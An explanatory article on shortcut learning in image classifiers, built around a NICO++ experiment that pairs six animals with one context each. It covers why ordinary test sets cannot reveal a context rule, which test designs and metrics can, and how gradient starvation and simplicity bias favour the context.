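# Heuristic memorisation in image classifiers trained with one context per class

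## What does it mean for a classifier to memorise a context instead of an animal?

Heuristic memorisation is a failure in which a machine learning system learns a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but does not define that answer. For example, if every bear in the training photographs stands on grass and every dog is in water, a program can label each picture correctly from the grass or water without recognising an animal. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, use the term for this behaviour and construct an example with six animals, each with one usual context. "Context" means everything a picture shows besides the animal's identity, including the background, lighting, season and general setting.

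### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as an array of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. TU Delft's *Course Notes GEO5017* describe the usual method as data-driven, meaning that engineers collect many labelled examples of each class, called the training set, and a learning algorithm learns from them how each class looks, without anyone writing down what a bear looks like.

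Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. ResNet-18, the network that Bansal and colleagues trained on the six animals, has about 11 million weights. During training, the algorithm runs a batch of pictures through the network, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the error, going through the whole training set many times. The usual goal is the lowest average error over the training pictures. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is what "standard training" means.

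*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) points out that a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets pictures and labels, but no account of what makes a bird one or the other. The network can learn to use any property of the picture that lowers its error. Such a property is called a feature, and it can be as local as a patch of fur or as broad as the darkness of the whole photograph.

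To test a trained network, engineers hold back some labelled pictures, called the test set, and count how many the network labels correctly. They usually split one collection at random, so the test pictures resemble the training pictures, including in how often bears appear on grass. A high score means that the network has learned something that works on new pictures of the same sort, though not necessarily what a bear looks like.

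### Six animals, six contexts

Bansal and colleagues took their pictures from NICO++, a large collection of photographs that Zhang, He and colleagues describe in *NICO++* (2022). They picked the six animal classes with the most pictures and paired each with one context: bears with grass, dogs with water, cats with autumn, birds with dim light, horses with the outdoors and sheep with rock. The training set therefore covers six of the 36 possible combinations of animal and context. The numbers below are counts of the pictures of each combination in all of NICO++, before any split into training and test sets.

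| | grass | water | autumn | dim | outdoor | rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bear** | 665 | | | | | |
| **dog** | | 886 | | | | |
| **cat** | | | 224 | | | |
| **bird** | | | | 414 | | |
| **horse** | | | | | 375 | |
| **sheep** | | | | | | 335 |

Two rules fit this grid perfectly. The animal rule labels a picture by its row, so any picture of a bear is labelled "bear". The context rule labels it by its column, so any picture with grass is labelled "bear", any picture with water is labelled "dog", and so on for the six columns. The two rules give the same label in every filled cell and different labels in every blank one. For example, the animal rule labels a bear standing in a river "bear", while the context rule labels it "dog".

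When no training picture falls in a blank cell, the correlation between class and context is complete. A single counterexample, such as a training picture of a bear in water, would make it incomplete.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a feature as a property that a function computes from the input, and count it as relevant to the task if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. Here, "which animal" and "which context" each take six values, so both are relevant. They call a feature core, meaning that it solves the task, if any two pictures share its value exactly when they share the true label. They state this for two classes, but it extends to six because it only compares pictures in pairs. Across all 36 cells, "which animal" meets this definition and "which context" does not, since a bear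 on grass and a dog on grass share a context but not a label. Across the six filled cells alone, both meet it. Whether grass is accidental or essential to being a bear therefore depends on pictures outside the training set.

### Where the pictures come from

The blank cells were left empty deliberately. NICO++ has 550 pictures of bears in water and 488 of dogs on grass, and its published counts for the thirty blank cells total about 9,500 pictures, more than three times the 2,899 in the filled ones. The collection is useful here because a researcher can create a correlation by leaving pictures out, then test the network on real photographs of the combinations missing from its training set.

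Zhang and colleagues built NICO++ to measure how well classifiers perform in contexts absent from their training data. Each image has a class label and a context label. There are 80 classes, half of them animals and the rest plants, vehicles and other objects. Ten common contexts apply to all 80 classes: water, grass, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each covers a range of scenes; "water", for example, includes swimming, a pool and a river. Every class also has ten contexts of its own, such as an action, a colour, a camera angle or an accompanying object.

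The team gathered the pictures by entering over 32,000 combinations of class and context, such as "dog sitting on grass", into search engines. The searches returned more than a million pictures, many of them wrong. Two annotators checked each one, and the team kept only those both agreed on, about 232,000 in all.

Web photographs don't fit neatly into a grid of classes and contexts. Each picture has one context label, but contexts can overlap, and a horse labelled "outdoor" may well be standing on grass. The class labels are imprecise too. The contexts specific to bears include "polar bear", "panda" and "wombat", which has 119 pictures even though wombats are not bears.

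A more important complication is that the training set of Bansal and colleagues contained more than the six filled cells. They restricted only the common contexts and kept all the contexts specific to each animal, such as roaring bears. By the published counts, the specific contexts of bears, dogs, cats, birds and horses hold over 4,500 pictures, against 2,899 in the six filled cells. Some of these contexts identify an animal as reliably as grass identifies the bear, since only horses, among the six animals, come with a carriage. But NICO++ lists "lying" as a specific context for bears, dogs and horses, with 130 to 144 pictures of each, so a network needs something else in the picture, possibly the animal, to tell these apart. The six-cell grid is therefore an idealisation of the experiment. Training strongly rewarded the real networks for using the context, but it also gave some reward for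 using other features.

### Two kinds of memorisation

Bansal and colleagues distinguish heuristic memorisation from example-level memorisation and illustrate both with one toy problem. Points lie on two concentric circles, and a small network has to predict which circle each point belongs to. It can learn the desired solution, a round boundary between the circles, from the positions alone.

If every point also has a plus or a minus that matches its label, the network can ignore the positions and map plus to one circle and minus to the other. This is heuristic memorisation, in which the network learns a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but has nothing to do with circles. If the experimenter instead shuffles the labels of the original points, nothing about a point predicts its label. The network can still fit the training set, but only by learning each point's label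 individually, which is example-level memorisation.

Large networks can memorise their training pictures, reaching perfect accuracy on them without learning anything general. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An Inception-type network reached 100% accuracy on those pictures but 9.78% on the test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test set.

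This is a clear case of memorisation only if the labels are truly random. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains in its appendix that the shuffle must allow a picture to get its own label back by chance. Otherwise, the label "dog" would imply that the picture does not show a dog, and a network could use that information instead of memorising.

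For Bansal and colleagues, the network memorises the mapping from feature to label, so the context rule counts as memorised even though it covers thousands of pictures and works on new ones. In the grid, that mapping has six entries, from "grass: bear" to "rock: sheep". Nothing about grass makes an animal a bear. The entries are true of one collection because somebody filled six cells and left thirty blank. The network can't derive them from anything else, so it has to learn them from the data, much as it would learn a random label.

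Saying that a classifier memorises a context stretches the usual sense of the word. According to *FairDropout* (2025), researchers often define memorisation as a model's ability to predict atypical examples correctly. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) uses the word only for features specific to a single example, and treats misleading features shared by many examples separately. By that definition, a network that follows the context rule has memorised nothing. The narrower definition is useful for training sets with a few counterexamples, where, as Steinmann and colleagues note, a large network may use the shared feature for most pictures and memorise the exceptions. A training set in which context and class are completely correlated has no such exceptions.

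The wider usage is partly justified, since in both cases the network learns accidental features of its training data, but the two failures look very different on new pictures. A network that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on them, so an ordinary test set reveals the problem, whereas one that has memorised an association between grass and bears still labels new bears correctly as long as they stand on grass. Bansal and colleagues also remark that a function encoding individual data points has to be much more complex than one encoding a shortcut, and they report that the two kinds of memorisation have opposite effects on a network's internal activity.

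### Shortcut learning and spurious correlation

Most research on this behaviour uses other names, most commonly shortcut learning, a term from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. One of its examples is a network that recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach. It also sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules, such as memorised random labels, work only on the training pictures. Shortcuts, including the context rule, also work on a test set of the same kind but fail on different data. The intended solution, here the animal rule, works on all three.

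Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation in the data spurious if it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. They separate correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being mostly on water, from those introduced by sampling. Bansal and colleagues deliberately created their six pairs through sampling, matching dogs with water, for example, although dogs do not live there.

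Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for this problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) criticises the field for being split among terms. "Clever Hans" refers to a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. Li and colleagues find three definitions of a shortcut feature in use: one that fails when the data change, one whose link to the label is not causal, and one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. Grass as a sign of bears fits the first two definitions but need not fit the third, because a meadow is not a fragile pattern of pixels.

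Li and colleagues propose a measure that compares two features on pairs of pictures where they conflict. For the six animals, the first set of pairs shows the same animal in different contexts, and the second shows different animals in the same context. Each pair scores 1 if the model gives both pictures the same label and 0 if not, minus 1 if the true labels are the same. A model that follows the context rule averages −1 on the first set and +1 on the second. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two averages, which for this model is 1, the maximum. A model that follows the animal rule averages 0 on both sets, so its bias is 0. The six filled cells contain no conflicting pairs of either kind, so the measure is undefined on the training pictures.

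None of these definitions makes the context rule wrong in itself. Steinmann and colleagues observe that someone might want to sort bird pictures by habitat, and the bird would then be the spurious feature. If its six labels were renamed, the same training set could equally well teach a network to recognise grass, water, autumn, dim light, outdoors and rock. The preference for the animal comes from the people who chose the word "bear" as a label, and the network never receives the word's meaning.

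## Why can ordinary test pictures not show which rule was learned, and which pictures can?

The animal rule and the context rule give the same label in each of the six filled cells, and an ordinary test set only adds more pictures from those cells. To find out which rule a network follows, an experimenter needs pictures on which the rules disagree, and must also exclude other reasons the network might mislabel them.

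### The diagonal training set

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a general form of this situation. Their pictures vary in several properties, called cues, which all have the same number of values, L. With two cues, X_ij is a picture with value i of the first cue and value j of the second. In the running example, i is the animal, j is the context and L is 6. Each context has the same number as its usual animal, so bears and grass are both 1, dogs and water are both 2, and so on.

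A diagonal training set contains only the pictures X_ii, each with the label i. These are the six filled cells on the grid's diagonal. The animal task labels any picture X_ij as i, and the context task labels it as j. On the diagonal i equals j, so both tasks give each training picture the same label.

The next step is from rules to networks. Let θ be one complete setting of a network's weights, and call it a solution to a set of labelled pictures if the network makes no errors on them. Θ_animal is the set of all solutions to the animal task on the full grid, Θ_context is the same for the context task, and Θ_diag is the set of all solutions to the diagonal training set. Scimeca and colleagues prove that

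Θ_animal ⊂ Θ_diag, Θ_context ⊂ Θ_diag, and Θ_animal ∩ Θ_context = ∅.

Every network that labels all 36 cells by animal fits the training set perfectly, and so does every network that labels them all by context, but no network can do both on all 36 cells. Error is never negative, so a network with zero average error over a set of cells has zero error in each of them. A network that solves either task on all 36 cells therefore also solves it on the six diagonal cells, which make up the training set. No network can belong to both Θ_animal and Θ_context, because it would have to label a bear in water both "bear" and "dog".

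This result concerns only the labels and does not guarantee that a given network can learn either rule. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the network is large enough to reach 100% training accuracy with any of the cues. That seems reasonable for networks that can fit even random labels.

Many rules besides these two also fit the training set. If a rule must give every picture in a cell the same label, the training set fixes the labels of six cells. Each of the other 30 can take any of six labels, so 6³⁰ rules, or about 2.2 × 10²³, fit perfectly. About a billion of them (2³⁰) label each cell by either its animal or its context. The others include rules that call a bear in water a sheep. The full count is even higher, because a network can label two pictures from the same cell differently.

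### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. A procedure that selects predictors only by this performance cannot distinguish between them.

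They distinguish this from what they call a structural failure, where the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the misleading feature. Their example is a network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the photograph doesn't contain, so a network that ignored it would lose accuracy. The six animals can be classified without the misleading feature. The bear, for example, is normally visible on its grass, so a network that recognised bears could score as well as one that recognised grass. The data lack positivity, which in causal inference means that every relevant combination has some chance of occurring. Here, 30 of the 36 combinations have no chance of occurring.

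Networks trained in the same way should share a structural failure, but when the data are underspecified, arbitrary choices can affect the outcome, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures identical except for the seed produced networks with different shortcuts. An experimenter therefore can't draw conclusions about the training set from one network's poor score and needs several training runs. The seed doesn't always matter much, since Scimeca and colleagues found largely the same preferences among cues over ten runs.

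In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues call a training set underspecified when several cues each allow 100% training accuracy. They use an imagined opponent to show why no training method can solve the problem from diagonal data alone. The opponent waits until training is over to announce the task. If the network follows the context, the opponent says the task was to name the animal, and vice versa. Either task is consistent with the training data. They remark that claimed solutions to this problem usually rely on some hidden extra information.

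### Why a random split inherits the problem

Suppose engineers set aside a random fifth of the pictures as a test set. Accuracy on that set is the average of the cells' accuracies, weighted by each cell's share of the test pictures. The 30 blank cells have no test pictures, so the network's behaviour there doesn't affect the score, and all 6³⁰ rules get the same result. Collecting ten times as many test pictures or repeating the split doesn't help. Training several networks and keeping the one with the best held-out score doesn't help either, because the rule that follows the animal scores no higher than the others.

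In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used pictures of dog breeds that mostly appear on one background each. All the training methods they compared scored 98–99% on ordinary test pictures, but when the backgrounds changed, the scores were much lower and differed widely between methods.

In the actual experiment of Bansal and colleagues, a random split would have been a little more informative, because the six-entry context rule doesn't cover the contexts specific to each animal. A network that knew only the six entries would make some errors on pictures with those contexts. But a high score still wouldn't show that a network recognises animals, since it could identify a horse by a carriage, for instance. These pictures may also include unlabelled counterexamples to the rule. For example, a picture of a dog lying on grass could be filed under "lying", with no label recording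 that the dog is in the bears' context.

### Pictures that separate the rules

Five kinds of test picture can distinguish the rules. The table gives the scores four idealised classifiers would get, with equal numbers of pictures in each cell. One classifier follows the animal in half the pictures where animal and context conflict, and the context in the other half. A dash means the classifier's description doesn't determine its score.

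| Test pictures | Animal rule | Context rule | Animal in half the conflicts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched cells (ordinary test) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Balanced grid | 100% | 16.7% | 58.3% | 16.7% |
| Swapped contexts | 100% | 0% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Contexts never seen | 100% | 16.7% | – | 16.7% |
| Background only, scored by the context's usual animal | – | 100% | – | 16.7% |
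| Animal only | 100% | 16.7% | – | 16.7% |

**A balanced grid** has the same number of pictures in all 36 cells. The context rule is right in the six matched cells and wrong in the other 30, where the animal and the context conflict, so it scores 6/36, or 16.7%. A network that follows the animal in half the conflicts is right in the matched cells and on half the pictures in the other 30, so it scores 21/36, or 58.3%. A network that follows the animal in a share p of the conflicts and the context in the rest scores (1 + 5p)/6. Bansal and colleagues tested their networks on pictures balanced across the common contexts of NICO++.

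In pictures with **swapped contexts**, each animal appears in another animal's usual context, for example bears in water, dogs in autumn, cats in dim light, birds outdoors, horses on rock and sheep on grass. This is the harshest of the five tests because a classifier that learned the context rule gets every picture wrong. Lynch and colleagues used this test on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In one version, the training pictures mostly show bulldogs in jungle, dachshunds on mountains, Labradors in snow and corgis in desert, with a small share of each breed on beaches. The test pictures show bulldogs on mountains, dachshunds in snow, Labradors in desert and corgis in jungle.

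Each swap covers only six of the 30 blank cells. There are 265 ways to redistribute six contexts so that no animal keeps its own, and some may be much harder than others, since a white sheep probably stands out better in dim light than a black bear. Lynch and colleagues tested one combination for each version of their data set, and sorted the versions into easy, medium and hard by how well standard training did on them. Shifting every context by one animal, then by two, and so on up to five, gives five swaps that together cover each blank cell once.

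**Contexts never seen** in training are sand, winter, indoor and dark, the four common NICO++ contexts that Bansal and colleagues didn't assign to any animal. The context rule doesn't specify a label for sand, but any rule that uses only the context must give all six animals on sand the same label. It is therefore right for one of the six and scores 16.7%, whichever label that is. New contexts can also resemble old ones, so a network that associates dim light with birds may well call every animal in the dark a bird.

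In **background-only** pictures, the experimenter removes the animal. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) removed the object from pictures in nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. They covered the object with a black rectangle or repeated strips of the surrounding background, or blacked out its exact silhouette. All three methods can leak information about the object. For example, a silhouette keeps the outline, and a rectangle shows the object's size. A network they had trained only on objects against black still got about 23% of the background-only pictures right, compared with 11% for guessing.

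Filling the hole with plausible scenery avoids leaving a rectangle, but a neural network used for this might learn to complete a damaged flower by adding an insect. Xiao and colleagues decided against using one for that reason. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used one but chose the area to remove by hand and inspected every result, because automatic filling often left parts of the object behind.

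A high score on background-only pictures shows that a network can get the label from the context, but not that it would do so with the animal in view, because it may use the context only when it has no better cue.

**Animal only** pictures show a cut-out animal on a plain backdrop. The animal rule scores 100% on them, and a rule that uses only the context has to give them all the same label. But the backdrop can itself act as context. For the network trained on six animals, black might count as dim light and therefore as a sign of a bird. Bersch and colleagues tried black, white and random noise as backdrops and found little difference, which suggests that their networks weren't reacting to one particular colour.

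### What the errors show

In the table, the context rule and random guessing both get 16.7% on the balanced grid, so a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a network that has learned the wrong rule from one that has learned nothing. Comparing accuracy on the matched cells with accuracy on the others does distinguish them, but interpreting intermediate scores requires more information.

Scimeca and colleagues score the same pictures once for each cue. With K cues, the unbiased accuracy for cue k is the average, over all L^K cells, of the probability that the network's output equals the cell's value of that cue:

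acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k].

For the six animals, when the network is shown a bear in water, the correct answer is "bear" under acc_animal and "dog" under acc_context. A network provably scores 1 on acc_k only if it follows cue k everywhere, and its score for every other cue is then exactly 1/L. A network that follows the context rule therefore scores 100% on acc_context and 16.7% on acc_animal.

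In the 30 conflicting cells, a picture can count towards at most one of the two scores, so their sum can't exceed 7/6, or 116.7%. The network that follows the animal in half the conflicts and the context in the other half reaches this limit, with 58.3% on both. Another network might follow the animal equally often but give some third answer in the remaining conflicts. Its acc_animal would also be 58.3%, but its acc_context would be only 16.7%, because it doesn't use the context.

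A sum well below the limit means that many of the answers fit neither rule. Scimeca and colleagues found a case like this in photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal. They suspected a further cue that nobody had labelled. Unbiased accuracy can detect only cues that the experimenter has labelled.

Another common measure is worst-group accuracy, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) defines as the lowest accuracy in any combination of class and background. The context rule scores 0%. This measure can distinguish networks with the same average accuracy. For example, a network that follows the animal in half the pictures of every blank cell averages 58.3%, and so does one that follows the animal throughout 15 blank cells and the context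 throughout the other 15. The first network's worst-group accuracy is 50%, and the second's is 0%.

Some researchers report an average that weights each group by its share of the training set, but Roder and Schweighofer reject this for tests whose groups differ from those in training. In Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water, they count 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures as showing a bird on its usual background, so a rule that used only context would still get a weighted average of 95%. For the six animals it would get 100%, because the blank cells, which have no training pictures, get zero weight.

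Worst-group accuracy can be misleadingly low when there are many small groups. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time in each of the 36 cells, and each cell has 50 test pictures. The lowest of the 36 measured accuracies will typically be about 68% by chance alone.

The most direct check is to see which wrong labels the classifier gives, using a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each label. In the swapped test, a classifier using the context rule would label every bear in water a dog. A network that failed to recognise the bear and picked one of the five wrong labels at random would choose "dog" in only a fifth of its errors. If far more than a fifth of the errors go to the animal shown in that context during training, the context is probably affecting the answers.

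Lynch and colleagues found this pattern in the version described above. The network's most frequent error was to label dachshunds as Labradors. The test pictures showed dachshunds in snow, where the training pictures had shown Labradors. But each breed had only one test background, so dachshunds may also have looked more like Labradors to the network than the other breeds did. Showing the same animal in several contexts would test whether resemblance explains the errors. If the network labels bears as dogs in water, as sheep on rock and as birds in dim light, resemblance between animals can't be the reason.

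On a balanced grid, the usual confusion matrix cannot distinguish the context rule from random guessing. The bears are spread evenly over the six contexts, so the context rule labels a sixth of them "bear", a sixth "dog" and so on, and likewise for the other animals. Every entry of the matrix is therefore the same. To detect the rule, an experimenter has to count the labels by context instead of by animal, or make a separate matrix for each context.

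A single number for how often the network follows the animal rather than the context can hide how often it chooses neither label. A well-known benchmark in research on shape and texture uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets the shape right in 8% of these pictures and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. They also criticise considering only a preselected list of labels. Across the networks they tested, shape accuracy on the benchmark was 20% with the shorter list and 4% with all the labels the networks had learned. For the six animals, the equivalent mistake would be to discard every picture that the network labelled as a third animal.

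A conflict picture can also favour one cue over the other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the benchmark strengthens texture relative to shape by spreading it over the whole picture, including the background. Grass around a distant bear has a similar advantage because it fills more of the picture. An experimenter who records how much of each picture the animal fills can check whether the classifier follows the context only when the animal is small.

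### Other reasons for a fall in accuracy

A network's accuracy may fall sharply outside the usual contexts even if it has not learned a context rule. When experimenters make test pictures by pasting an animal onto a new background, the animal may have rough edges or keep a rim of its old background. These flaws could make the network fail whatever the new background is.

Xiao and colleagues control for pasting artefacts by comparing two test sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class, and in the other it gets a background from a random class. Both sets contain the same kinds of artefact, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the BG-gap, measures the effect of the background's class. One of their networks lost about 21 percentage points of accuracy between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, but about 6 of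 those points were already lost with backgrounds of the right class.

Bersch and colleagues tested different degrees of mismatch between object and background. They made almost 954,000 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds, and ranked each pairing by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the class of the pasted object and the class of the object it replaced. Average accuracy over 35 networks fell by 14.5 points from the closest pairings to the most distant. Since every picture was pasted, pasting artefacts could explain this fall only if they got worse with distance. They measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, such as size, position and outline, and none correlated with distance more strongly than 0.027. Accuracy still fell by 9.9 points after they adjusted for placement, size, and how hard each background and cut-out was. In a separate sample, adjusting for the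 contrast at the object's edge made almost no difference.

This is good evidence against pasting artefacts, but it leaves other explanations open. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the mismatch in meaning from visual compatibility, which is how well a particular object visually fits a particular scene. A more distant background may also be both more unusual for the object and more misleading, and a falling curve alone doesn't show which matters. To find out, one would again have to check whether the wrong answers are the background's class.

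Tests on contexts absent from training are hard to interpret because the scenery itself is unfamiliar. If no training picture contained sand, the network's features may respond to sand unpredictably, and it could fail to recognise a bear there even if it ignored the context everywhere else. Swapped contexts largely avoid this problem, because the training pictures included plenty of grass and water and only the combinations are new. If accuracy falls on swapped pictures and the network mistakes each animal for the one usually shown in that context, this is much stronger evidence for the context rule than a fall in accuracy on sand.

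Real photographs of the blank cells, which NICO++ provides, have no pasting artefacts, but the animal can be more visible in some than in others. A swimming bear may show little more than its head, and a network could miss it for that reason alone. The second network that Bansal and colleagues trained can be used to check this, because its balanced training set shows every animal in all the common contexts. If that network recognises swimming bears and the one trained on six pairs calls the same pictures dogs, the photographs are clear enough, and the difference comes from the training data.

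## Why does training tend to settle on the context?

The six filled cells fit the animal rule and the context rule equally well, so a preference for either must come from the training process: the network's architecture, its starting weights and the steps that change them. Most explanations begin with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to favour simple functions over more complicated ones that fit the training data just as well. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that networks show this tendency even before training, and that much research links it to their good performance on new data. The bias becomes a problem when recognising the context, such as grass, takes a simpler function than recognising the animal, such as a bear.

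"Simple" can mean quick to learn, strong in the input, or common among possible weight settings. Each meaning has its own mechanism, and the mechanisms lead to partly different predictions.

### Networks learn easy cues first

Researchers can test the role of speed by timing how long a network takes to learn each cue alone, then training it on both together. In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) did this with three classes of black-and-white pictures, each 30 by 30 pixels. One cue was the distribution of the pixels, which were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was a code of three small symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. Each cue used 27 pixels, so neither filled more of the picture.

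The networks needed about 95 passes through the training set to learn the distribution alone and about 849 to learn the symbols alone. A network trained on both cues together scored 96% on pictures that had only the distribution and 33%, the chance level for three classes, on pictures that had only the symbols. Using up to ten hidden layers made little difference. The networks were still able to learn the symbols. When Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of the training pictures a misleading distribution, the score on symbols alone rose to 85%.

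*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment from 2020 in which Shah and colleagues found the same preference with more natural pictures. Each example joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one with a truck. The trained networks relied only on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks did the same, as did groups of networks that voted together.

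In both experiments the two cues were perfectly correlated, as they are in the six-cell grid, and training settled on the easier one. But learning grass first wouldn't matter if the network learned bears afterwards, so something must also stop it from doing so.

### A worked example

Suppose every training picture shows either a bear on grass or a dog in water, and each picture is represented by two numbers. The context signal is 3 for grass and −3 for water, and the animal signal is 1 for a bear and −1 for a dog. Logistic regression, which is a neural network without hidden layers, multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. It predicts "bear" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

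Both weights start at zero. For any training picture, the score in favour of the correct label, called the margin, is

m = 3w_context + w_animal.

The usual error measure for classifiers, cross-entropy, is here log(1 + e^−m). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

Δw_context = 3ηq and Δw_animal = ηq, where q = 1/(1 + e^m).

The number q is the probability the model still gives to the wrong label. Since q is the same in both updates, the context weight always grows three times as fast as the animal weight. If the animal weight is k, the context weight is 3k.

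On a training picture the two signals agree, and the score is 3 × 3k + 1 × k = 10k in favour of the correct label. For a bear in water, the context contributes 9k towards "dog" and the animal contributes k towards "bear", so the model answers "dog" by a margin of 8k. The context signal is three times as strong as the animal signal but counts nine times as much, because it is also multiplied by a weight three times as large. In general, a context signal of size c and an animal signal of size a give a score of k(c² + a²) when they agree and k(c² − a²) in favour of the context when they conflict, so the stronger signal wins every conflict, however small its lead.

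When the animal and the context indicate different classes, the animal determines the prediction only if its weight is more than three times the context weight. The table shows why training does little to increase the animal weight. The steps assume a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps (approx.) | Context weight | Animal weight | Score on training pictures | Score for the context in a conflict | q |
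|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 27% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.67% |
| 220,000 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.0045% |

After 1,500 steps the model assigns over 99% probability to the right answer on every training picture, and the gradient for the animal weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067. Doubling the weights from there takes over 200,000 more steps. If the pictures had no context signal, the animal weight would have reached about 2.6 in the first 1,500 steps instead of 0.5. The context keeps the animal weight small by removing the errors that would have made it grow, not by interfering with the animal signal itself.

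### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues extended it to strong and weak features in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They give the example of a network trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it makes no errors, so it gets no training signal to learn chess.

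They define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that, with two classes and two slightly coupled features, the stronger feature starves the weaker. The proof includes a penalty on large weights and treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is accurate only for extremely wide networks.

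In the worked example, both weights grew from the start in a fixed ratio of 3 to 1. Layers can make the outcome more extreme. Suppose each weight is the product of two adjustable numbers that start out equal, as in a very simple two-layer network, and both products start at 0.01. Each product now grows in proportion to its current size as well as its signal, like compound interest. By the time the context's product has grown a hundredfold, to 1, the animal's has grown only by the cube root of a hundred, to about 0.046. The ratio is then about 22 to 1, and the model already assigns 95% probability to its training labels.

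*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how two-layer linear networks learn when training starts from small weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on nonlinear networks in which deeper networks relied more on the easier of two features.

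Evidence that starvation operates in ordinary deep networks is less direct. If the weaker feature goes unlearned because scores grow until the gradient disappears, penalising large scores should help the network learn it. Pezeshki and colleagues added such a penalty to a ResNet-50 trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender where it was lowest rose from 40% to 83%. This fits their account, but their variant of the penalty had four settings to tune, and it could have helped in other ways. The training set also contained 1,387 blond men, so the correlation between hair colour and gender was not complete.

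### Why more training doesn't help

The steps in the table get slower but never stop. Mathematicians have proved where unlimited training would take the weights of a linear model. If some weighting of the signals classifies every training picture correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, that gives every training picture a margin of at least 1.

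In the worked example, the animal alone would need a weight of 1 to reach that margin, and the context alone would need 0.333. Using both, with a weight of 0.3 on the context and 0.1 on the animal, gives a slightly smaller total size of 0.316. The maximum-margin solution therefore uses both cues in proportion to their strength, and this 3 to 1 ratio is the limit that training approaches.

A single counterexample changes the weights that training tends towards. For a bear in water to have a margin of at least 1, the animal weight minus three times the context weight must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both this and the original condition are 1 for the animal and 0 for the context. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that this holds however rare the counterexamples are. It is therefore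 puzzling that real classifiers still rely on context when their training sets contain counterexamples.

Part of the explanation is that an early preference for the context fades slowly. Early in training, when the model gives similar probabilities to every class for each picture, each step moves the weights towards the average picture, and the average bear picture shows grass. If a share p of the pictures follow the correlation, the context's contribution relative to the animal's is at most of the order of ln(p/(1 − p))/ln t after training time t. Because ln t grows so slowly, the early preference lasts. When p reaches 1, the bound becomes infinite, which agrees with the worked example, where the context's contribution always stays larger than the animal's.

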